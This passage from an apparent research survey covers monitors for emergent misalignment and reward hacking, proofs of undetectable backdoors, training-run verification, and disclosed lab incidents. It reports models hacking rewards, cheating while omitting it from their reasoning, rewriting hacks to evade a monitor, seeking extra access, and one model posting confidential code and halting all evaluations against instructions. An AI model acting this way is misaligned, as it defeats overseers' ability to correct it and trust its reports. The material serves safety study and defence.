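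The team calibrated a monitor for each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on four fine-tuning datasets. They tested each monitor on three other datasets with three seeds each, which gave 468 checkpoints in total. In behavioral tests, 217 of these exceeded the 6 percent threshold for being dangerous. The table compares the seven traits with other signals the team gave to similar predictors.

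| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The persona vector caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but it flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Training loss missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints. It was still better than guessing, perhaps because loss falls as training goes on and later checkpoints are more often dangerous.

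The low error rates depend partly on the prediction method. A simple linear predictor using the seven traits missed 16.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1 percent of safe ones. Dangerous checkpoints were also unusually common in the test. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than 4 percent of the persona vector's. The estimate for the seven-trait monitor may be too pessimistic, because all five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

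The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behavioral test crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Its average lead was 0.4 steps. Its main use is therefore to avoid running expensive tests at every checkpoint.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a kind of control that the gradient-peak claims lack. They trained some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on harmless answers to the same questions. Training on the harmless answers also moved the activations a long way, up to 72 percent as far as the dangerous advice did in the Llama model. But the monitor flagged only 0.9 percent of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous ones, and every one it missed was close to the threshold. The pattern across the seven traits evidently separated harmful from harmless training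 better than the total amount of change did.

It did not transfer reliably to new conditions:

- When the team trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it for that model reduced the figure to 16.4 percent.
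- Monitors calibrated on clean models failed on a model that was already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix this.

Calibration also depends on including dangerous examples. When the team removed all the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data from the calibration set, the monitors missed 68 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or reinforcement learning. A backdoor would be especially hard for this monitor to detect, because the 115 neutral prompts probably wouldn't contain the trigger.

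### Why a rising reward is ambiguous

In reinforcement learning, the reward curve can look the same whether a model is learning the task or learning to cheat. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a coding problem, and four earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6, whether it solved the problem or tricked the test. In both cases the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the average reward rises.

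He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how a reward can keep rising while the model gets worse. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on math problems without giving the grader the correct answers. The model answered each problem several times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward. If the model gives that answer with probability p, fully optimizing for the reward would change the probability to

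p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40 percent, while the correct one has 30 percent. With β set to 1, three rounds would raise the wrong answer to 64, 83 and then 93 percent, while the correct one would fall to about 3 percent. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction.

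This reward initially worked as well as one based on correct answers, but later it kept climbing while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the training settings, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Runs trained on 128 or fewer problems did not collapse.

Other logs can reveal some of these failures. The team also tried several rewards based on the model's confidence. One made answers abnormally short and two others made the model repeat itself, so logging answer length or reading sample answers would have exposed the problem. Majority voting caused a slower decline with no such obvious symptom. The entropy of the model's predictions fell faster than in training with correct answers, but successful training can lower entropy too.

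MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that learning to hack rewards can make a model misaligned more generally. This gives developers a reason to catch reward hacking early, even when the task is unimportant.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for reward hacking in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. For each answer, their monitor averages the classifier's estimates over tokens and layers and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

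They tested the classifier on versions trained with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples, which it had not seen. Its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against another language model's judgments of the answers. The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and toward the end of Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the beginning could work on Llama and fail on Qwen. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it did not track how hacking developed during reinforcement learning. The classifier also needed a model that had already learned to hack.

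Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) removed that last requirement in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* by building their monitor before the reinforcement learning that taught the model to cheat. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote programs in an environment based on MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. It could earn rewards dishonestly by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, ending the test early with a success code, or altering the test report.

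Ustaomeroglu and Qu used another language model to write examples of cheating, of considering a cheat but rejecting it, and of solving the problem honestly. They ran these examples through the original GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated, and trained a small network to compress the model's activations into a short list of numbers, one of which indicated cheating. They then froze this monitor and applied it to a version of the model that often cheated after 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

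The monitor flagged an answer if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Among 553 answers from the later model, it flagged every one that contained a known exploit and produced 14 false positives. Ten of those 14 included reasoning about an exploit, such as a plan to cheat in a response that ended before the model wrote any code. The false positive rate was about 4 percent, assuming cheating was about as common in these answers as in a separate set of 64 problems, where the cheating rate was 37.5 percent.

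These results come from one model and one environment, and the monitor's training examples described the same exploits that the later model used. The correct labels came from fixed rules for recognizing known exploits. If the model had invented a new exploit, those rules might have labeled the answer honest, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an exploit it hadn't seen described.

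Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor during training, in one version by reducing the reward for answers it flagged. Cheating stayed low for 720 steps with all three random seeds, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the monitor. A simpler linear classifier worked about as well for this purpose. The original monitor still detected nearly all known examples of cheating when the researchers ran those examples through the models trained this way.

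In the other version, they added the monitor's score directly to the training objective, so the gradient could change the activations that the monitor reads. By step 720, known examples of cheating no longer triggered the original alarm. Google had a comparable problem when a penalty accidentally reached a model's written reasoning (covered later). A low score from a monitor used in training is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped cheating. A laboratory that trains a model against a monitor would need a separate check, such as a second monitor that doesn't affect the reward or the gradient.

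## Proofs of what cannot be detected and what can be verified

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would evade every practical detector, including ones not yet built, provided that the attacker controls certain parts of training and the inspector doesn't. Other researchers have looked for ways to verify that a training run followed its declared recipe, usually by repeating parts of the run.

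### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. In their example the client is a bank, and the company secretly sells loan applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. An honest company runs the agreed training procedure. A dishonest one runs a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key for changing its answers. The backdoor is undetectable if every practical test A gives almost the same results on both kinds of model:

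|Pr(A flags an honest model) − Pr(A flags a backdoored model)| ≈ 0

"Practical" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A test that flags 3 percent of honest models and 3 percent of backdoored ones cannot distinguish between them.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. White-box undetectability holds even if the inspector has every weight, while black-box undetectability holds only if the inspector is limited to submitting inputs and reading the answers. Statistic-access undetectability is weaker still and covers an inspector who sees only averages such as the expected loss, which is roughly what an engineer sees when watching a loss curve.

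These definitions concern computational indistinguishability, which depends on limits to computing power. Suppose an inspector receives a million binary digits that came either from a million coin tosses or from a good random-number generator that stretched a secret seed of 256 digits. Only 2²⁵⁶ seeds exist, so the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-digit sequences. An inspector with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always identify the source correctly. No computer could finish that search, so in practice the two sources look the same.

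Statistical indistinguishability is stronger because it holds even against unlimited computing power. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 51 percent of the time. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences in probability:

d = ½ (|0.50 − 0.51| + |0.50 − 0.49|) = 0.01

Suppose one of two equally likely coins is tossed, and their chances of landing heads differ by d = 0.01. After a single toss, nobody can guess which coin it was with better than (1 + d)/2, or 50.5 percent, accuracy. Ten thousand tosses would give much more information, but an inspector usually has only one model to examine, which corresponds to a single toss.

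### Which models the theorems cover

| Result | What the inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers to queries | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | All weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
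| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Any network that the developer scrambles before release | Secure scrambling of programs is possible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor |

The white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that anyone with a fast, reliable test for the backdoor could use it to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find unusually short steps between its points. The result also rules out fast, reliable spectral tests, unless one of them can break cryptography based on these problems.

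Someone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the backdoor's key and use it on any other input. The backdoor may also give the attacker no advantage over an outsider, since later researchers found that an outsider can produce stronger misleading inputs for the same model without the key.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to any training method. They assume that the developer obfuscates the finished network, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Their proof's obfuscation method is far too slow for practical use, and ordinary published weights aren't obfuscated.

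The strongest form of hiding comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers using random weights, which training never changes.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they can't greatly magnify small differences or erase large ones.
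- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The key lets the attacker take any input and produce a quite different one that the network treats as nearly identical. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

d ≈ √(m/n)

With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this gives 0.01, the same as for the two coins. Hiding the backdoor doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, so a breakthrough in solving lattice problems wouldn't expose it. Such a breakthrough might let other people find equally good misleading inputs, though, because the proof that they can't does depend on cryptographic assumptions.

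The bound is nearly tight. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an inspector who sums the squares of the first layer's weights gains an advantage of about √(m/n), which shrinks toward zero as the compression increases. Their demonstration network, for pictures of clothing, compressed 784 pixels (n) to 256 numbers (m). That makes √(m/n) 0.57, so at that size the bound gives little assurance that an inspector would fail. The team leaves a precise estimate for real networks to future work.

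None of the white-box results covers an ordinary language model, in which training changes the weights in every layer and developers don't obfuscate the trained model. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether a white-box backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive further training.

A proof shows that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent never changes it, which would protect a black-box backdoor from later fine-tuning. But the rewritten network has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss function, so a developer who tried to fine-tune it would see a gradient norm of zero and no progress.

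### Watching the run without controlling its randomness

Even a complete record of training would not expose the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues or of Bogdanov and colleagues. In both cases the attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's fixed random weights. Everything in the log is computed from those weights, the data and later random choices. If an inspector can't distinguish the tampered weights from honestly sampled ones, further computation on them can't make the difference easier to detect. The inspector therefore can't find the backdoor from the loss curve, gradient norms or checkpoints, just as they can't find it from the finished model.

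If an inspector controls the randomness, the attacker has nothing left to tamper with in these constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the company could prove it drew them fairly, or several independent servers could generate them together. A client who checks the data and every calculation but not the randomness could still receive a backdoored model.

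The theorems therefore matter most to someone who downloads weights from a stranger or outsources training. They matter less to a laboratory that generates its own random numbers, as long as no insider can replace the generator. They have little bearing on attacks by an outsider who plants documents on the web, since that attacker chooses neither the starting weights nor the training code. Monitoring the entire process should also expose the Kalavasis backdoor, because the attacker inserts it between training and obfuscation.

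### When poison leaves no visible curvature

Attackers who can change only the data are harder to analyze. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods had already detected some of it. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) has since identified conditions under which poisoning works but one spectral method can't detect it.

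The method looks at how sharply the loss curves as an input changes. In principle, a backdoor should make the model unusually sensitive in the direction of the trigger, which shows up as a spike in the curvature. Granziol studied this in kernel regression, a simpler model that describes very wide networks. It predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training examples. The similarity of two inputs at distance r is

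similarity = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples, and a triggered input lies at distance r from them. If the poison dominates the prediction there, it shifts the prediction by

shift = similarity · m / (m + c)

where c measures how strongly training resists fitting individual examples. The resulting spike in curvature is

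spike = (r² / ℓ⁴) · shift²

An inspector can't see the spike if it is smaller than the curvature that clean data already produce. That happens when r is much smaller than ℓ, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime. In the illustration below, ℓ is 1, m is four times c, and clean data produce a curvature of 0.05.

| Distance r | Shift in the prediction | Spike | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.125 | Yes |
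| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.0063 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.000064 | No |

As the triggered input gets closer to the poisoned examples, the attack becomes slightly stronger and the spike almost disappears. The similarity function is flat near its peak, so the model gives an input very close to the poisoned examples their label, and small changes to that input barely affect the output. Linear models don't have this flat region, and the spike has no built-in delay in these models.

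Deep networks may create near-clones by themselves, because training tends to pull all examples with the same label together in the last layers. In Granziol's experiments on small color photographs, poisoned images were indistinguishable from their original class in a simple plot of the pixels, but the network's internal features had moved toward the attacker's class. As the share of poisoned images increased, the attack began working before the trigger appeared in the direction of greatest curvature.

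The proof covers only this test, in a simplified model with tightly clustered poison. It doesn't rule out detection through other signals, such as the per-example gradients that GradSentry uses. Penalizing the model's sensitivity to its inputs made the attacks less effective but also made the model less accurate on clean images.

### Verifying a run by repeating it

A verifier can check how a model was trained without knowing what a backdoor looks like. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. Others soon found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training requires.

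Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close those gaps. Their developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The seed has to come from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a cryptographic hash, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The d's are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that lets the developer run the same data more than once. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so a developer can't choose convenient starting weights or design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step. This removes the free choice of randomness that the white-box theorems depend on.

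Repeating a segment is expensive, so Choi and colleagues also developed a cheaper test based on memorization. A model briefly does better on text it has just trained on than on held-out text:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example

In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this difference was largest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text. A verifier can check for this pattern using 1 percent of the examples and about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. The test detected transcripts spliced together from two runs, checkpoints that nobody had trained, and segments in which the developer had secretly skipped data.

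Testing the data can't reveal secret additions, because the verifier has no copy of them. When the researchers added 5 percent of computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But they say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model writes the data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance.

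### Different machines, different answers

An honest repeat of a segment may not match the original exactly, because computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different processors divide the work differently, which changes the order of additions, and the small differences accumulate over millions of additions.

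Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get identical results from different types of processor. The developer computes with 64-bit numbers, rounds them to 32 bits after each stage, and records which way it rounded certain borderline values. The verifier then rounds those values the same way. Three types of Nvidia processor produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 with 117 million.

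When training can be reproduced exactly, the two sides can compare runs by exchanging only hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they check the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half in which the disagreement began, and so on. With 1,800 checkpoints, about 11 comparisons locate the first checkpoint that differs. However, the verifier has to repeat the whole run to produce its own hashes. A cryptographic proof would avoid that, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images.

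Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept small differences instead of eliminating them. They ran the same training on various processors and measured how much the gradients normally differed. A segment fails if its gradients differ by more than that. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest segments and caught every attack they tried, including one designed to stay within the permitted difference while changing selected answers. Checking stretches of 2,000 steps at once reduced storage almost 2,000-fold in a test on a Qwen3 model. Random checks added 14.3 percent to the total computation, excluding the initial measurements.

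A verifier cannot use submitted logs of gradient statistics as a substitute for repeating the training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small networks with at most about 500,000 weights. Their software recorded at least 15 statistics per step, including the loss, gradient norm and size of the weight change, and compared each run with the verifier's own run. In some runs, the developer skipped part of the training and filled the log with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics. The best detector's ROC-AUC on these runs was 0.56, close to guessing, because nothing in the log tied its plausible numbers to an actual computation.

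The same statistics were better at detecting direct tampering with the gradients. If an attacker reverses the sign of a share s of the gradient's entries, a measure of how consistently those entries point one way falls to

(1 − 2s)² of its normal value

Reversing 30 percent leaves 16 percent of the signal, and the check caught every such run. Reversing 10 percent leaves 64 percent, and the check missed every such run for two of the three types of network. Repeating ten random segments caught every run with reversed gradients at all levels tested.

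### The chance of catching one altered segment

Suppose a run has n segments, the attacker alters one, and the verifier repeats k of them at random. Every segment is equally likely to be in the sample, so

chance of catching it = k / n

If the segments are equally long, k/n is also the share of the run that the verifier repeats. A 95 percent chance of catching the attacker therefore requires repeating 95 percent of the run, however long each segment is. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, checking ten segments would have caught a single altered one between 1.5 and 12 percent of the time.

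The odds improve quickly when the attacker alters more of the run. If a share s of the segments is bad, each check misses with probability of about 1 − s, and

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The K2-Horizon flagship saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which divides its 450,000 steps into 1,800 segments. The table shows what random checks would achieve if the team had kept every checkpoint with its optimizer state.

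| Altered segments | Repeating 29 segments (1.6% of the run) | Repeating 180 segments (10% of the run) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 10% |
| 18 | 25% | 85% |
| 180 | 95% | More than 99.99% |

Random checks are therefore likely to expose a developer who faked much of a run to save money, but likely to miss a saboteur who needs only brief access. In the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high attack success rate. Those batches would fit within one 250-step segment.

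Telemetry can improve these odds by helping the verifier choose which segments to check. An unusually large weight change could move a segment to the top of the list, as it did in the experiment with added computer code. A careful attacker might leave no such sign, so some checks would still have to be random.

The developer also has to commit to the checkpoints, normally by publishing their hashes, before anyone chooses which segments to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues propose making a commitment after each pass through the data and then deleting every segment that the verifier didn't choose, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They point out that once the developer has seen all k choices, it can safely falsify the rest of the run. Giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked would fix this. The verifier should also confirm that each segment begins with the weights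 that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the model the developer released.

### Why poisoned data passes

A replay checks whether the developer trained the model as declared. If the declared dataset already contains 250 poisoned documents, the developer and the verifier both train on them and every segment passes, even if the verifier repeats the entire run on perfect hardware.

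Whether replay detects label poisoning depends on which data the developer declares. Nguyen and colleagues corrupted between 10 and 50 percent of the training examples, and replay rejected every run because the verifier trained on the uncorrupted data. If the developer had declared the corrupted data, both sides would have trained on it and their results would have agreed.

Su and colleagues' definition of honesty has the same limit, because it includes any run that follows the published task on supported hardware. A run with a faulty grader would also pass if the grader was part of the declared code, as would a run on a dataset that causes emergent misalignment, since both runs did exactly what the developer specified.

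Publishing a hash of the dataset before training can still help after someone notices a problem, because nobody can later replace poisoned documents with clean ones without changing the hash. An investigator using training data attribution would therefore know that the search covers the declared data. The successful replays would be evidence that the model had trained on that data, although a few undeclared batches could have escaped the random checks.

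## Training incidents that laboratories have disclosed

A full replay would not have detected most of the training errors that laboratories have disclosed, because the errors were in the laboratories' own code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported accidentally giving their graders access to the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is solving a task or cheating. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

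The table lists these errors and two cases of models misbehaving during or soon after training. The last column is an inference from how each problem worked.

| Incident | What exposed it | How long it went unnoticed | Would loss, gradient norm or reward have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a penalty reached written reasoning | Analysis of the run's solutions and reasoning | Not disclosed | Unlikely, and reward could have risen |
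| Anthropic: reward code could read reasoning | Not disclosed | Long enough to affect three models | Unlikely |
| OpenAI: graders could read reasoning | An automated scan of past runs | Until after the affected training | Unlikely |
| Anthropic: a new model took reckless actions | Use inside the company | Until after its first internal release | Unlikely, though transcripts contained hints |
| OpenAI: agents in training exchanged messages | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reward could have risen |

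### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

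These figures can be combined if the signs in the solutions rose at the same rate as the actual number of hacks. Suppose the model initially produced 100 hacks in a fixed number of solutions.

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting hacks by reading the reasoning would have shown a 10 percent decline, while the actual number rose by 26 percent. Searching for hacking-related words would have been even more misleading.

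An invented example shows how penalizing reasoning that mentions a cheat can encourage both cheating and silence about it. A model makes 32 attempts at a task. Eight pass by cheating and earn a reward of 1, and the rest fail and earn 0. Seven of the eight cheating attempts mention the cheat in their reasoning, so the penalty reduces their reward by 0.5. The average reward is then 0.14, and comparing attempts within the group gives an advantage of 3.3 to the silent cheat, 1.4 to each open cheat and −0.5 to each failure. The update makes both kinds of cheating more likely, but it reinforces the silent attempt more strongly than each open one.

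If all eight cheats became silent, a developer would see the average reward rise from 0.14 to 0.25 even though the model had not honestly solved a single problem. The gradient norm wouldn't help much either, since a developer can't tell from it whether the model is learning honesty or concealment.

A model might also mention its hacks less often for reasons unrelated to the penalty, such as needing less written planning for a trick it has used many times. In Google's comparison run, where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it comes from one comparable run and doesn't explain why the hacking itself increased. The effect could also be larger or smaller in a full production run.

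*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. If Google counted those cases only by reading the model's reasoning, the true number could be higher, since about one hack in nine went unmentioned even at the start of the small run.

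Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still does this better than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

### Anthropic's reward code

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses a similar error in the company's production models. Reward code could read the written reasoning in about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

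A grader's access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily change the reward. Code that only checks the total in a spreadsheet would ignore the reasoning, but a model that grades the whole response might score it differently because of the reasoning. Some of Anthropic's affected graders were models of this kind. The company does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

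Its tests do not settle the question. In one, a model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long reasoning, up from roughly zero for previous models. The error does not obviously explain the increase, because Opus 4.6, the model's immediate predecessor, had been trained with the same error. In another test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and it did just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in its exact choice of words, but it could still be leaving things out of its reasoning.

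Anthropic had made this kind of error before. The AI safety research organization Redwood Research lists two other cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning). One was a separate technical error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to keep reasoning away from the graders.

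Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have exposed the 8 percent error, as long as the reader knew what to look for. The chance that at least one of those examples comes from an affected episode is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The chance is at most about 1 percent for the error that affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples. A few hours of reading could have caught an error that later affected three models, but only if the company had saved the graders' inputs, which a log of loss, gradient norm and reward doesn't contain.

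An error can also pass from one model to the next. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says the oldest of these models had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. Even perfect records of the latest run would not show where such a habit began, so an investigator would also need records of the older runs.

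### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI found its error by building software that detects when training rewards depend on a model's written reasoning and running it on records of earlier runs. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers at Redwood Research, who published their assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

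To look for damage, OpenAI compared the rewards given by graders that could read the model's reasoning with those given by graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a score for how useful the model's reasoning is to a monitor, which stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on that score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

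Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error probably did little harm. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree on 3 percent of attempts because their instructions are worded slightly differently. A comparison with that much noise could fail to show that the reasoning changes a grader's verdict 1 percent of the time.

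A rare penalty could still matter. Suppose the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The share of all attempts that lose reward is

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in every 100,000. Even if each one lost a full point, the average reward would fall by only 0.000015, far too little to notice on a curve. Over a long enough run, however, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. The monitoring score could stay the same if the rest of its reasoning didn't change. The reviewer put the chance that the error suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying at around 3 percent.

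The answer depends partly on how much training the model received, which OpenAI considers commercially sensitive. The company ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model. This training did not substantially change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. Redwood Research considers this good evidence for those properties, but points out that rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear at a different rate.

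OpenAI's result may differ from Google's because its reward depended less on the reasoning. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, while OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores with or without the reasoning. The percentage of episodes exposed to a grader is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. A better test is to change only the reasoning in a saved attempt and check whether the reward changes.

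### Hints in the transcripts

Training transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each episode, contain far more information than a reward curve. Anthropic uses automated monitors to search them for misbehavior. It tested a key component of its monitoring on known reward hacks and on datasets that other researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment. The component reliably detected all the datasets and flagged about 90 percent of the hacks often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe. In one hack it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

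Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detectable hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. All the tested hacks still counted as severe after one attempt, but about 40 percent no longer did after many attempts. Anthropic considers the test with many attempts unrealistic because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they have no comparable chance to learn to avoid it.

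While Mythos Preview was in training, monitoring detected the model hacking rewards and sometimes trying to gain more access to its working environment when something blocked it. Anthropic nevertheless began using the model internally without recognizing how risky it was. The company later explained that it had seen loosely similar behaviors in training, but "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use."

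Early versions then behaved recklessly on real work inside Anthropic. *Section 4a*, from a set of notes on the model's system card (Anthropic's technical description of it), lists two examples. In one, the model posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. In the other, a user asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped everybody's. Anthropic noticed the most worrying behavior during this internal use, not in its tests. It attributes the behavior mostly to accidental generalization, in which a model carries a habit into situations unlike those it trained on. Examining the training data more closely might not have revealed how serious the problem would become.

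Anthropic also monitored activations. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes software that sampled transcripts from training and used sparse autoencoders to look for features linked to concepts like deception and reward hacking. The software flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them. Like an attribution ranking, a percentile cutoff selects something even in a harmless run, so the method's value depends on the filtering.

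Activations may be most useful when the written reasoning is incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but did not write this down. A monitor that read only the text would have had no direct evidence of that plan.

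### Agents that found each other

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect. The researchers' only general remedy was to monitor the agents manually, which they did not expect to remain practical.

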